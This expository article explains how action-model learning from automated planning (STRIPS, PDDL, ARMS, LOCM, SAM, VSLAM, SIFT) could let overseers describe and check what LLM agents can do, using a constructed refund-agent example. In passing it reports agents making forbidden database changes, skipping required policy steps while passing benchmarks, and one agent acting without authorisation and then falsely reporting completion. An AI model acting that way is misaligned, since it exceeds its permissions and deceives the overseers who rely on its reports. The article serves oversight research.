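# Action-model learning from automated planning as a means of overseeing AI agents

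## Action models and what an overseer would use them for

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that searches for sequences of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. A planning program, or planner, uses an action model, which describes what each available action requires before it can happen and what it changes. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote these models by hand. Since the 1990s, researchers have also inferred action models of existing systems from records of their behaviour or from their answers to test questions. These methods are now relevant to overseeing AI agents, because an agent built on a large language model usually comes without a compact account of what it does and when. An action model provides one that a person can read and a computer can check.

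### States, actions and plans

Planners describe the world with predicates, which are yes-or-no properties of objects, such as "customer c is verified". Replacing c with a particular customer gives a proposition, which is true or false at any given moment. A state is the set of propositions that are true at that moment. *AI Planning* (2024), a primer on the field by Chen, Verma and colleagues, explains that the notation uses a closed-world assumption, meaning that any proposition not in the set is false.

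The primer writes an action *a* as three sets of propositions. The set pre(*a*) holds its preconditions, add(*a*) holds what it makes true and del(*a*) what it makes false. The action is executable in a state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it then produces the state

*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which is the old state without the deleted propositions and with the added ones. A goal is a condition on states. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each one is executable in the state that its predecessor left behind, and in which the last state satisfies the goal.

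This way of describing actions comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program for planning what a robot should do. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) gives the example push(k, m, n), in which the robot pushes object k from place m to place n. The precondition is that the robot and the object are both at m. A "delete list" removes those two facts, and an "add list" adds the facts that both are at n.

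The notation needs no line to say that everything else in the room stays where it was. Earlier systems needed such statements. Cordell Green's problem solver, which treated planning purely as theorem proving, required its user to supply special axioms for whatever an action left unchanged, for example that objects keep their positions when the robot walks across the floor. In *STRIPS*, a technical note that preceded the article of the same title, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) proposed naming only the relations that an action affects and assuming that all others persist. This convention keeps models short, but anyone who reads a model under it will assume that an unlisted side effect does not occur.

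Push is a lifted (parameterised) action when its box and two places are left as variables. Replacing the variables with a particular box and two particular places gives a grounded action, which a robot can execute. A predicate with *k* arguments yields up to *n*<sup>*k*</sup> propositions in a world of *n* objects, and the number of grounded actions grows similarly, while the lifted description stays the same length.

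Most later work uses PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A committee wrote it for a planning competition in 1998 so that researchers could compare their planners on shared problems. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, meant the language to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which predicates exist, which actions are possible and what those actions do. They deliberately left out advice about which action to use for which goal, so a PDDL model describes what can happen but not what a particular agent will choose to do.

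### A refund in PDDL

In a constructed example, a customer-service agent can take three actions, and four propositions describe one customer's case: verified (the customer has proved their identity), paid, refunded and closed.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| verify | none | verified becomes true |
| refund | verified, paid, not refunded | refunded becomes true |
| close | not closed | closed becomes true |

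In PDDL the refund action, lifted so that it applies to any customer, looks like this:

```
(:action refund
  :parameters (?c)
  :precondition (and (verified ?c)
                     (paid ?c)
                     (not (refunded ?c)))
  :effect (refunded ?c))
```

The question mark denotes a variable. With a thousand customers there would be four thousand propositions and three thousand grounded actions, but still only three entries of this kind.

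The test pre(*a*) ⊆ *s* can only check that something is present, and refund also requires something to be absent. The 1998 grammar allows such negated conditions, but *Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition* (Bacchus, 2000) removed them from plain STRIPS actions. Under that rule, one can express the same condition by adding a predicate such as "unrefunded", which is true at the start and which refund requires and then deletes. This doesn't change what the agent can do, but a method that learns only positive preconditions will miss the ban on double refunds unless somebody has put "unrefunded" into its vocabulary, the set of predicates in which the learned model is written.

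Suppose the customer has paid and nothing else is true yet. The goal is a state in which refunded and closed are both true.

| Step | Action | Check of the preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | paid |
| 1 | verify | nothing required | paid, verified |
| 2 | refund | verified and paid hold, refunded does not | paid, verified, refunded |
| 3 | close | closed does not hold | paid, verified, refunded, closed |

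"Paid" stays true to the end because no action's effects include it. The agent could not have issued the refund at step 1 because "verified" was not yet true, and a second refund after step 2 would fail on the third condition. Closing can come at any point in the sequence, so there are three plans of this length.

Besides making plans, a computer can use the model to work out which states the agent can reach. Four propositions allow sixteen states, and the three actions can reach six of them from this starting point. No customer is refunded but unverified in any of the six. An overseer could establish that without running the agent, provided that the model is right. An overseer who reads the entries will also see that the preconditions of refund do not include "not closed", so the agent can pay out money on a case that it has already closed. Whether that is a fault depends on the company's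 rules, which the overseer can then check.

### What an overseer wants to know

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts through tools over many steps. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent as the model together with its scaffold, the surrounding program that turns the model's text into actions, executes them and returns the results. The definition includes the scaffold because the same model can get substantially different results under different scaffolds. In customer service, the tools are functions that look up or change entries in a company's database, and a written policy states when the agent may use them. Software enforces some of these rules, but the agent has to follow the others itself. In the constructed example, the payment system might well reject a second refund by itself, while the "verified" condition might appear only in the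 policy.

An overseer is the person or institution that must judge what such an agent can and may do. The overseer wants to know what results the agent can bring about, under what conditions, and with what side effects. In *User-Aligned Autonomous Capability Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems*, Verma and Srivastava (2024) argue that lay users need the same information to know the limits within which a system operates safely. They use "capability" to mean what a system can achieve through its own planning, as distinct from the single actions it can take. For the refund agent, a useful answer would be that it can refund any customer who has paid, does so only after verification, and changes nothing else in the account.

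Overseers have little public information about the safety of AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Relying on an agent's own account of its actions is also risky. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow a long, standing document, found that the agent's self-report was the least reliable part of the record. One agent offboarded an employee without authorisation and then reported that it had completed the required steps.

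### What a benchmark score leaves out

Overseers do have benchmark scores, which are success rates over a fixed list of tasks. The best-known benchmark for customer-service agents is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to handle the request with database tools while following an airline's or a retailer's policy. A program then computes the score *r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>. The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome, and the second is 1 if the agent gave the customer all the required information; otherwise they are 0. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks. Its chance of succeeding at a retail task in all of eight attempts was about 25%.

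Such a score is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it reflects only the end of the run. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could violate the policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass. Later measurements suggest that passing runs often skip required steps. An audit in *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that 25.4% of data-changing calls in passing airline runs, and 47.6% in passing retail runs, were made without an earlier lookup that the policy required. These figures depend on a fixed set of guard rules that define which lookups were necessary, and a change made without a required lookup may still be correct, perhaps by luck. Likewise, the score would not show whether an agent had performed a verification that leaves no trace in the database.

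The opposite error also occurs. Some τ-bench tasks contain a request that the agent should refuse, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing would have an empty list of capabilities, yet according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), it scores 38% on the airline tasks, slightly more than GPT-4o.

A success rate also doesn't show where the failures lie. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, observe that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. They ran 15 models five times on each task, and on τ-bench they used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, but wrong charges and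 refunds remained the most common violation across all models. However, a language model judged the violations, and that method has its own problems.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how serious those problems can be, using 2,160 runs on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In runs without additional safeguards, agents made forbidden changes to the database 11.1% of the time (19.3% for the airline, 0.8% for the retailer). Human annotators confirmed 11 such cases in a sample. A language model acting as judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up, and a stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

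A much cruder check caught all 11 without any language model. It compared whether the task called for a change with whether a change had occurred. But the benchmark's answer key specified whether a change was called for, and a company that handles live requests has no answer key. It could instead use a precondition such as "verified, paid and not refunded", which a program can test before any refund as long as it can look up the three facts.

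One version of the constructed agent behaves as the model above describes, and another refunds anyone who has paid, verified or not. If every customer in the tests proves their identity at the start, both versions get full marks. Their action models differ only in the line `(verified ?c)`, which the overseer needs to see.

An action model thus has roughly the form an overseer needs, a description of what the agent can do, when, and with what side effects. It applies to every state its vocabulary can describe, including states that no test list contains, so one wrong line can mislead the overseer in many situations. An engineer can't simply write down a language-model agent's action model from its code, so the model has to be learned from the agent's behaviour. Classical planning assumes that actions always have the same outcome and that the state is fully visible, but neither holds in a conversation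 with a customer. The question is whether an action model learned under such conditions can still serve as the overseer's description of the agent.

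## Inferring action models from recorded behaviour (1994–2013)

Planning researchers began to learn action models automatically because writing them by hand was slow and error-prone. Gil (1994) observed in *Learning by Experimentation* that the people who write them often forget unusual preconditions and side effects. In *A review of machine learning for automated planning*, Jiménez, de la Rosa and colleagues (2012) still called accurate models a bottleneck. They added that nobody may yet know what an action will do for a Mars rover or an underwater vehicle.

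Action models are learned from traces. A trace records one run, listing the actions taken and, where visible, the states between them. Learning is easiest when every state is visible. If an action turns state *s* into *s′*, its add effects appear in *s′* \ *s* and its delete effects in *s* \ *s′*. Its preconditions must be among the conditions that held before every recorded execution.

But other conditions will also have held every time. Suppose that in every recorded refund the customer had paid and proved their identity, and the case was still open. The learner gets the effect right, but it also lists "not closed" as a precondition, although the constructed agent can refund on a closed case. One recorded refund on a closed case would remove the mistake. Until then the model is too strict, and Jiménez and colleagues warn that planners using such models fail on problems that have solutions.

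### Refining a model by experiment

Gil's system, EXPO, started with an incomplete model and corrected it while acting. Before each action, it checked that the listed preconditions held, and afterwards it checked that the listed effects had occurred. In one of Gil's examples, the description of opening a door lacks the condition that the door must be unlocked. Plans that use this description work as long as the doors are unlocked, so a long run of successes doesn't show that the model is right.

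When an action that has worked before fails, such as opening a door, EXPO looks up what was true every time it succeeded. The condition missing from its model should be among these facts, because it must have happened to hold each time, and EXPO runs experiments to find out which one it is. EXPO usually discovers a missing effect later, when it finds that some fact has changed unexpectedly. It then repeats the actions it has executed since it last observed that fact and monitors each one closely.

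Gil tested EXPO by deleting preconditions at random from two complete models, one describing a robot's actions in 14 rules and the other describing the machining of metal parts in 120. In one robot test, EXPO could carry out its plans for every test problem after 40 training problems, although it had not recovered all the deleted preconditions. In another robot test, it could carry out very few of its plans, because the training problems had never led it into the situations that mattered in the test.

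The method needs reliable observations on demand and permission to experiment. An overseer who doubts that the refund agent requires verification could test it by sending it an unverified customer. An overseer with only last year's log can't run this test, and most later work in this period started from logs.

### Choosing the most plausible model: ARMS

*Learning action models from plan examples using weighted MAX-SAT* (Yang, Wu and Jiang, 2007) dropped the requirement that states be visible. Its system, ARMS (action-relation modelling system), receives the vocabulary and a set of successful plans. Each plan comes with its initial state, its goal, and its actions with the objects they involved, but may come with no information about the states in between.

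ARMS first replaces particular objects with variables, so that it learns one lifted description per action. It then treats every possible line of the model as a yes-or-no question, such as "is 'verified' a precondition of refund?", and collects constraints that plausible answers should satisfy. Some of them apply to any single action *a*:

pre(*a*) ∩ add(*a*) = ∅ and del(*a*) ⊆ pre(*a*).

An action does not add facts it already requires, and it deletes only facts it requires. ARMS draws other constraints from the plans. If one action often precedes another and they share objects, ARMS assumes that some fact connects them. The earlier action may make true a fact that the later one requires, both may require the same fact, or the later action may restore a fact that the earlier one deleted. If a plan includes an observed fact, some earlier action must have produced it, and the last relevant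 action before the observation must not have deleted it.

These constraints can conflict, so ARMS gives each one a weight. For example, the weight of a link between two actions is how often that pair appears in the training plans. ARMS then passes the weighted constraints to a solver for weighted MAX-SAT, the problem of choosing true-or-false values that maximise the total weight of the satisfied constraints. ARMS keeps the definitions of the actions that the solution explains best and repeats the process for the rest.

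In the refund example, verify often precedes refund, and the right explanation is that verify adds "verified" and refund requires it. But ARMS could also satisfy the constraint by making "paid" a precondition of both actions. A further constraint, that whatever an action adds should be useful to some later action, favours the right explanation but assumes that plans contain no idle steps. Suppose the agent verifies customers only because the policy requires it, and the payment tool would accept anyone. The log looks the same and ARMS still lists "verified" as a requirement of refund, so the model doesn't show whether software enforces the rule.

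Yang and colleagues tested ARMS on six domains from a 2002 planning competition, each a set of planning problems with the same actions and predicates. A planner generated 200 plans for each domain, 160 for training and 40 for testing. The error rate is the share of learned preconditions that do not hold when the action occurs in a test plan. The table gives the error rates when ARMS was given no intermediate states. Ranges show where the rate varied with how frequent a pair of actions had to be before ARMS tried to explain it.

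| Domain | Predicates | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zenotravel (air travel) | 5 | 0 |
| Driverlog (drivers, trucks, packages) | 5 | 0.05–0.09 |
| Depots (crates, hoists, trucks) | 6 | 0.12–0.27 |
| Satellite | 8 | 0.20–0.26 |
| Freecell (a card game) | 11 | 0.47 |
| Rover | 25 | 0.66–0.68 |

ARMS did well with small vocabularies and badly with the two largest, where it had to ignore all but the most frequent pairs of actions to keep the computation feasible. Most of the Depots model matched the original, but it wrongly leaves a loaded crate at the depot after the truck has driven away. This happens because loading makes the crate both "in the truck" and "at the depot", and driving changes only the truck's location. Yang and colleagues meant the output as a draft for human experts to edit.

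Even a low error rate would give an overseer limited assurance, because the tests can miss some mistakes in the learned model. If a precondition is missing from the model, no test plan can violate it, so the omission never counts as an error. A false precondition may also go undetected if it reflects a regular pattern in the planner's output, because the same planner generated the test plans. Increasing the training set from 32 plans to 160 left the error rates about the same, whereas giving ARMS some of the intermediate states reduced them.

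### Keeping every model that fits

ARMS returns one model even when several fit the traces equally well. Amir and Chang (2008), in *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models*, keep all of them. Their method maintains a set ρ of pairs ⟨*s*, *R*⟩, in which *s* is a state the world may be in and *R* is a possible account of what every action does. When the agent takes action *a*, each pair moves forward according to its own account:

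ρ′ = {⟨*s′*, *R*⟩ : ⟨*s*, *R*⟩ ∈ ρ and *R* leads from *s* to *s′* under *a*}.

After each observation, even a partial one, the method deletes the pairs that contradict it. In Amir and Chang's example, an agent at a locked door has three keys and doesn't know which one fits. The set starts with three pairs, one per key. If the agent tries the first key and the door opens, the method keeps only the pair in which that key fits, and if the door stays locked, it keeps the other two.

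Storing such a set explicitly can take space on the order of 2^(2^*n*) for *n* propositions, which is feasible only for tiny worlds. Amir and Chang instead store it as a logical formula, which they update after each step. For STRIPS actions, the updates take polynomial time under certain conditions, such as when every recorded action succeeded. In their experiments, the method remained exact in domains with more than 300 propositions.

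To get a readable model, Amir and Chang had to pick one from the formula, and their solver tended to pick models whose actions had no preconditions. The training sequences contained no failed actions, and a successful action is always consistent with having no preconditions. They added a rule of thumb inspired by ARMS, that an action which makes something true requires it to be false beforehand. They report that the learned preconditions were still often inaccurate. For the refund agent, the rule would correctly supply "not refunded" as a precondition of refund, but it could never supply "verified" or "paid". It would also forbid verifying a customer twice, which is possible and harmless.

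The full set is more useful to an overseer than any single model in it. If "verified" is a precondition of refund in some of the surviving models but not in others, the overseer knows that the log is not enough to determine whether refund requires it.

### State machines from action sequences alone: LOCM

All these methods need someone to supply the predicates. LOCM (Learning Object-Centred Models), described in *Acquisition of Object-Centred Domain Models from Planning Examples* (Cresswell, McCluskey and West, 2009), needs only the names of the actions and the objects they involved, which is roughly what a transaction log contains. It can learn a model from so little because it makes strong assumptions about the model's form. It assumes that each type of object has one finite-state machine, meaning a fixed set of states connected by actions, and that a given action always has the same start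 and end states for objects of that type.

LOCM starts by giving every action its own start state and end state. Whenever one action directly follows another in an object's history, LOCM merges the end state of the earlier action with the start state of the later one. Suppose the refund agent's log lists its actions on each order. The table shows the state machine before any data and after each of two orders.

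| Recorded for one order | States merged | Resulting machine |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | none | verify: 1 → 2; refund: 3 → 4; close: 5 → 6 |
| verify, refund, close | 2 = 3 and 4 = 5 | verify: 1 → 2; refund: 2 → 4; close: 4 → 6 |
| verify, close | 2 = 5, so 2 = 4 as well | verify: 1 → 2; refund: 2 → 2; close: 2 → 6 |

The machine learned from the first order allows exactly one refund, between verification and closing. In the second order, the customer proved their identity and then dropped the request. Nothing improper happened, but this order forces the states before and after a refund to be the same. Refund now leads from state 2 back to state 2, so the model permits any number of refunds on one order.

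In *Generalised Domain Model Acquisition from Action Traces*, Cresswell and Gregory (2011) traced this fault to the assumption that each type has a single state machine. In the Driverlog domain, LOCM had given trucks only one state, so its model let two drivers board the same truck one after the other. LOCM's successor, LOCM2, allows several machines per type, and an object is always in one state of each.

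LOCM2 lists which actions directly followed each action to find where it needs another machine. In the refund log, verify was followed by refund or close, and refund only by close. A single machine can reproduce such lists exactly only if any two of them are identical or have nothing in common. These two share "close" but differ otherwise, so a single machine has to permit a pair that never occurred, a refund directly after a refund. Cresswell and Gregory call such a pair a hole. LOCM2 searches for the smallest group of actions that includes the hole and whose machine is consistent with the log. Here refund alone is enough, and its machine has one arrow, from "not yet refunded" to "refunded". The new machine forbids a second refund because an action must be possible in every machine that contains it.

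The result still differs from the agent's true action model. It lacks the condition "paid" because no action in the log changes whether the customer has paid, and LOCM can detect only conditions that actions change. Cresswell and colleagues acknowledge that this leads to missing preconditions. The states also have no meaningful names, so a person has to work out that "order_state2" means "verified". LOCM needs far more data to learn relations between objects than to learn the state machines. In a simulated tyre-changing world, it needed 125 recorded steps to find the state machines but 2,327 to learn relations such as which container a wrench is in.

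LOCM could learn from records of human behaviour. For *Acquiring planning domain models using LOCM*, Cresswell, McCluskey and West (2013) modified a computer version of Freecell to log people's moves. LOCM recovered how cards move, but not fixed rules such as which card may lie on which. With three lines of hand-written hints about those rules, a planner could use the model. Cresswell and colleagues also foresaw applying LOCM to transaction logs, and since 2025 researchers have learned related state machines from the logs of language-model agents.

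### Errors in the log

ARMS and LOCM both assume a correct record. One duplicated line is enough to make LOCM learn a wrong model. If the log shows two refunds in a row where only one took place, LOCM merges the states before and after a refund, and the learned model allows double refunds. LOCM2 can't repair this, because the pair is now in the data and no longer counts as a hole.

*A review of learning planning action models*, by Arora, Fiorino and colleagues, lists badly calibrated sensors and mistakes by human annotators as sources of such noise. Its example of a method built for noisy data is AMAN (action-model acquisition from noisy plan traces), which Zhuo and Kambhampati published in 2013 and tested on several planning domains. AMAN treats the correct trace as unknown and the recorded one as a distorted copy, and it estimates the action model using a probabilistic model that links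 the two. A single counterexample is enough to rule out a hypothesis when the data are clean, but in noisy data a strange entry may be an error or the only sign of a rare behaviour, which may be what matters most to an overseer.

### Coincidences and untried actions

Even a perfectly accurate log contains only what happened to occur. Cresswell and Gregory trained LOCM2 on competition plans for a lift that takes passengers to their floors. No passenger in those plans reboarded after getting out, because that would have wasted a step, so in the learned model passengers who have arrived can never board again. In the model learned for a parcel-delivery domain, a package that comes off a truck can only go onto an aircraft, because no plan had moved one from truck to truck. Similarly, the Freecell players' log contained only 88 of the 96 legal pairings of a card with the card beneath it in a column,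 because putting an ace on a two is never useful.

Cresswell and Gregory call this heuristic learning and see some benefit in it, since a planner saves time if its model leaves out pointless moves. For an overseer it is a serious defect, because the model can rule out actions that the agent is able to take but hasn't taken yet. The refund log, for example, contains no refund on a closed order, so the machines don't allow one, although the constructed agent would pay it.

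The refund agent's traces, like its benchmark score, look the same with or without the verification rule if every customer proved their identity first. Any method that learns from such traces alone must produce the same model for both versions, whatever its constraints and however many traces it has. The method's built-in biases determine which model that is. A learner that keeps every condition that always held would list "verified" as a precondition for both, falsely reassuring the careless agent's overseer. If the learner instead favours short lists of preconditions, it would omit "verified" for both and wrongly suggest that the careful agent may issue refunds without verification.

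More varied behaviour would help, and Cresswell and Gregory suggest learning from random actions instead of purposeful plans. However, Jiménez and colleagues point out that random behaviour leaves many actions untried, because their preconditions hold only after specific sequences of actions that rarely occur by chance. A company is also unlikely to let an agent issue refunds at random. Some later methods for learning from traces come with proofs about which errors the learned model can contain, but telling the two refund agents apart still requires a run in which an unverified customer asks for money. Gil's experiments created such situations deliberately, and since 2019 researchers have developed the idea into systematic queries to an agent.

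## Learning from traces with guarantees (2017–2026)

A learned action model can permit a step that would fail or forbid one that would work. ARMS and LOCM can make both mistakes, and users can't tell from the output which ones a given model contains. Since 2017, researchers have built learners that are proven either to avoid one of these errors or to produce a correct model if the traces are rich enough.

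### Safe action models

In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) considered agents that can neither experiment nor recover from a failed step, such as nanobots delivering a drug inside a human body. Their learner learns only from records of successful runs, in which every state is fully visible.

The method treats a state as a complete list of literals, where a literal is a proposition or its negation. Each recorded transition ⟨*s*, *a*, *s′*⟩ limits what action *a* can require and change:

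pre(*a*) ⊆ ⋂ *s* and ⋃ (*s′* \ *s*) ⊆ eff(*a*) ⊆ ⋂ *s′*.

The intersections and the union run over all recorded executions of *a*, and eff(*a*) contains the literals that *a* makes true, including negated ones. As before, a precondition must have held before every execution, and any literal that became true must be an effect. Within these limits, Stern and Juba choose the most preconditions and the fewest effects possible.

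Suppose the refund agent's log contains one run. The customer has paid at the start, and the agent then verifies, refunds and closes.

| Action | Learned preconditions | Learned effect | True preconditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| verify | not verified, paid, not refunded, not closed | verified | none |
| refund | verified, paid, not refunded, not closed | refunded | verified, paid, not refunded |
| close | verified, paid, refunded, not closed | closed | not closed |

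The effects are already right, but every action has too many preconditions, such as "not closed" for refund. A second run in the order verify, close, refund removes that condition and makes the entry for refund correct. The entry for close loses "refunded" but still requires "verified" and "paid" until the agent closes a case without them.

Stern and Juba prove that such a model is safe, meaning that whenever it permits an action in some state, the action is possible there and leads to exactly the state the model predicts. The action is possible because the learned preconditions include all the true ones. The prediction is correct even though the learner can miss an effect. It misses one only if the effect's literal was already true before every recorded execution, and in that case it has listed the literal as a precondition. The model then permits the action only where the missed effect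 would change nothing.

The price is that the model may be too strict to solve a solvable problem. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, calculated how many traces keep this risk low. Their algorithm, SAM (safe action-model learning), applies the same rules to lifted actions, so that a refund to one customer also teaches it about refunds to others. It needs at most

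*m* ≥ (1/*ε*) · (2*N* ln 3 + ln(1/*δ*)) traces, where *N* = Σ<sub>*F*,*A*</sub> Π<sub>*t*</sub> arity(*A*, *t*)<sup>arity(*F*, *t*)</sup>.

Here *ε* is the acceptable probability that the learned model cannot solve a new problem, and *δ* is the acceptable probability that the traces are too unrepresentative for the model to meet this target. *F* ranges over the predicates, *A* over the lifted actions and *t* over the object types, and arity is the number of arguments of a given type. *N* is the number of ways to fill a predicate's arguments with an action's parameters.

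The formula comes from counting the possible models. Each of the *N* combinations can appear in the preconditions as it is, negated or not at all, and likewise in the effects, so there are 3<sup>2*N*</sup> possible models. If a model is too strict for more than a share *ε* of runs, the probability that it is consistent with *m* random traces is at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>. The bound makes *m* large enough that the sum of this probability over all possible models stays below *δ*.

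The refund agent has four predicates and three actions, each taking one customer as its argument, so *N* is 12. For *ε* = *δ* = 5%, the bound is 588 traces, regardless of the number of customers. Stern and Juba's earlier bound counted every grounded action separately, so with a thousand customers it would require more than 300 million traces. In practice, SAM often needs very few. Juba and colleagues tested it on twelve domains from planning competitions, and it recovered the true model from at most two traces in each.

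The bound applies only to new problems that come from the same source as the traces. If one customer in ten thousand asks for a refund after the case is closed, a model that forbids such refunds easily meets a 5% target. SAM also assumes that actions always have the same outcome, that preconditions are plain lists of literals and that an action's parameters refer to different objects. If a log shows only transfers from an account to itself, and each one flags the account, nobody can tell whether a transfer flags the sender or the recipient. Juba and colleagues extended SAM to handle this case by permitting an action only where its effects are certain.

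### Which errors are cautious

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) calls a learned model sound if it allows only transitions that can really happen, and complete if it allows all that can. Stern and Juba's safe models are sound but understate what can be done. That is the right way to err when a planner uses the model to choose its next steps, but an overseer who wants to rule out a harmful outcome needs a complete model. If no sequence of steps leads to the outcome in a complete model, none does in reality. Soundness alone does not guarantee this, because the harmful step may be missing from the model.

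This is how SAM would mislead the overseer of the careless refund agent, which skips verification. If every customer in the log proved their identity before getting a refund, SAM lists "verified" as a precondition. The safety theorem still holds because every refund the model permits would succeed.

Aineto and Scala's algorithm, VSLAM, learns a sound model and a complete model together, an idea that later work on the capabilities of black-box agents takes up. It tracks the strictest and the most permissive lists of preconditions that fit the data. Successful executions shorten the strictest list, as in SAM. The most permissive list starts empty and grows only when an action fails. A failure means that at least one precondition was false, and that precondition must be among the literals that held before every success.

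After the two runs above, the complete model permits a refund in any state because the log contains no failures, which would needlessly worry the overseer of the careful agent. Suppose an unverified customer who has paid then asks for a refund and the agent refuses. Of the conditions that held before every successful refund, only "verified" was false, so VSLAM adds it to the complete model as a precondition. If the customer had also not paid, the refusal would have left two candidate preconditions, and the complete model would permit a refund whenever at least one of them holds. The careless agent would have refunded the unverified customer who had paid, and VSLAM would have deleted "verified" from the sound model instead.

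A complete model must also include every effect consistent with the log. Every customer who received a refund in the log was already verified, so the log is consistent with a refund itself setting "verified" to true. The complete model therefore has to allow several possible outcomes for one action, which makes it harder to read and plan with. In Aineto and Scala's tests on four planning domains, the complete model usually predicted better early in training, and the sound model overtook it as traces accumulated.

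VSLAM can also reveal that its assumptions are wrong. If an agent grants a refund in one state and later refuses it in an identical state, no action model of this form fits both records, and the set of candidates becomes empty. The log may contain errors, or the vocabulary may lack a predicate that distinguishes the two states. An empty set is much better for an overseer than a plausible model that hides the contradiction.

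### Recovering the vocabulary: SIFT

SAM and VSLAM need visible states and a given vocabulary. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2025; first posted in 2024) presents SIFT, an algorithm that needs neither. Like LOCM, SIFT needs only the sequence of actions and the objects each action involved, but it comes with proofs about what it recovers.

SIFT defines a predicate only by the set of actions that change it. For each possible set, it tests whether there could be a property that exactly those actions change. The test assumes that every effect changes something, so an action never makes true what is already true, or false what is already false. Of any two consecutive changes to the same property of the same object, one must therefore make it true and the other must make it false. SIFT checks whether it can label each action in the set as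 always making the property true or always making it false, without contradicting any trace. The check is fast, and SIFT keeps every property that passes.

In the previous section, LOCM learned from two orders, one with verify, refund and close, and the other with only verify and close. The table shows how SIFT would treat some candidate properties.

| Actions that change the property | What the two orders require | Result |
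|---|---|---|
| refund | nothing | kept |
| verify, refund | opposite directions | kept |
| refund, close | opposite directions | kept |
| verify, refund, close | three directions that all differ | rejected |

The last candidate is impossible because there are only two directions. Unlike LOCM's model, SIFT's does not allow repeated refunds on one order. SIFT's model contains a property that only refund changes, and refund can switch it on only once.

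SIFT then determines an action's preconditions much as SAM does, by keeping every condition that held before all of the action's recorded executions. Its refund action therefore also requires "not closed" until the traces include a refund of a closed order. Like LOCM, SIFT misses "paid", because no action changes it. For such fixed facts, SIFT only records which objects each action has been applied to, so somebody has to supply the list of refundable orders for any new set of customers.

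The refund agent also breaks SIFT's central assumption, since it can verify the same customer twice. If the log contains even one such repeat with no other action in between, the two steps would have to switch "verified" in opposite directions although they are the same action. SIFT would then reject every property that verify changes, and the model would no longer include the verification requirement. A duplicated log entry would have the same effect. Gösgens and colleagues suggest rejecting a property only after several traces contradict it, but they have not implemented this.

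A subtler problem in the table is the property that refund switches on and close switches off. No real property of an order works this way, but the traces cannot refute it, even if a third order goes verify, close, refund. A model with this property would fix in advance, for each order, whether the refund or the closing has to come first. To refute it, SIFT needs evidence that both actions were possible in the same state of the same order. Gösgens and colleagues call traces with this evidence extended traces. A company's log rarely contains it, because each order has only one history, but a test environment that can return to a saved state could supply it.

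SIFT is sound and complete in a narrower sense than the one Aineto and Scala use. Gösgens and colleagues first prove a result about traces that all start from the same state, change every changeable predicate at least once and cover all the relevant facts. The model learned from such traces can reproduce all of them, and if one leads to a state where a recorded action is impossible in the true domain, that action is also impossible there in the model. They also prove that there is always some finite set of extended traces from which SIFT learns a model equivalent to the true one. But there is no general way to recognise such a set, and they think the question may be undecidable. An overseer with a particular log therefore can't know from the theorem whether the learned model is right.

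Gösgens and colleagues tested SIFT on 14 standard planning domains, learning from five random traces each. They checked the learned models on larger problems, using both possible and impossible action sequences. In 12 domains, the model learned from traces of 25 to 800 steps passed every check. It passed none in Grid, where a robot opens locked cells with keys, and 4% in Sokoban, where it pushes boxes. Even 10,000 steps did not help, because random behaviour soon leads into dead ends. When they added an action that undoes the damage (locking a cell again, or pulling a box), SIFT learned both domains. SIFT may therefore struggle in customer service, where many steps, such as paying out money, are hard to undo.

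SIFT's models also take some effort to read. For a sliding-tile puzzle whose standard description has two changeable predicates, SIFT found 26. All are correct, but most are redundant, such as one that records whether the gap is to the left of a given position. Like LOCM's states, the predicates have no meaningful names.

### Incomplete actions and states

In STRIPS, an action must name every object it affects. Moving a tile in a sliding-tile puzzle means naming the tile, its old position and its new one, whereas a player only presses "up". *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) introduces SYNTH, which learns from actions in this shorter form. The states must be visible, but they can omit predicates that follow from the others, such as the position of the gap.

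SYNTH looks for descriptions that fit exactly one object in every state where the action occurs. Each description may use the objects already found. For "up", SYNTH finds the position without a tile, then the position above it (in the puzzle's notation), then the tile there. If the refund tool takes only a customer as input, SYNTH could identify the affected order as "the order that this customer has paid for", if no customer in the log ever had two. Jansen and colleagues prove that SYNTH recovers an equivalent model from a suitable finite set of traces if such step-by-step descriptions exist. In their experiments, the actions included about half the objects that STRIPS would require, and the learned models passed every check in all the domains.

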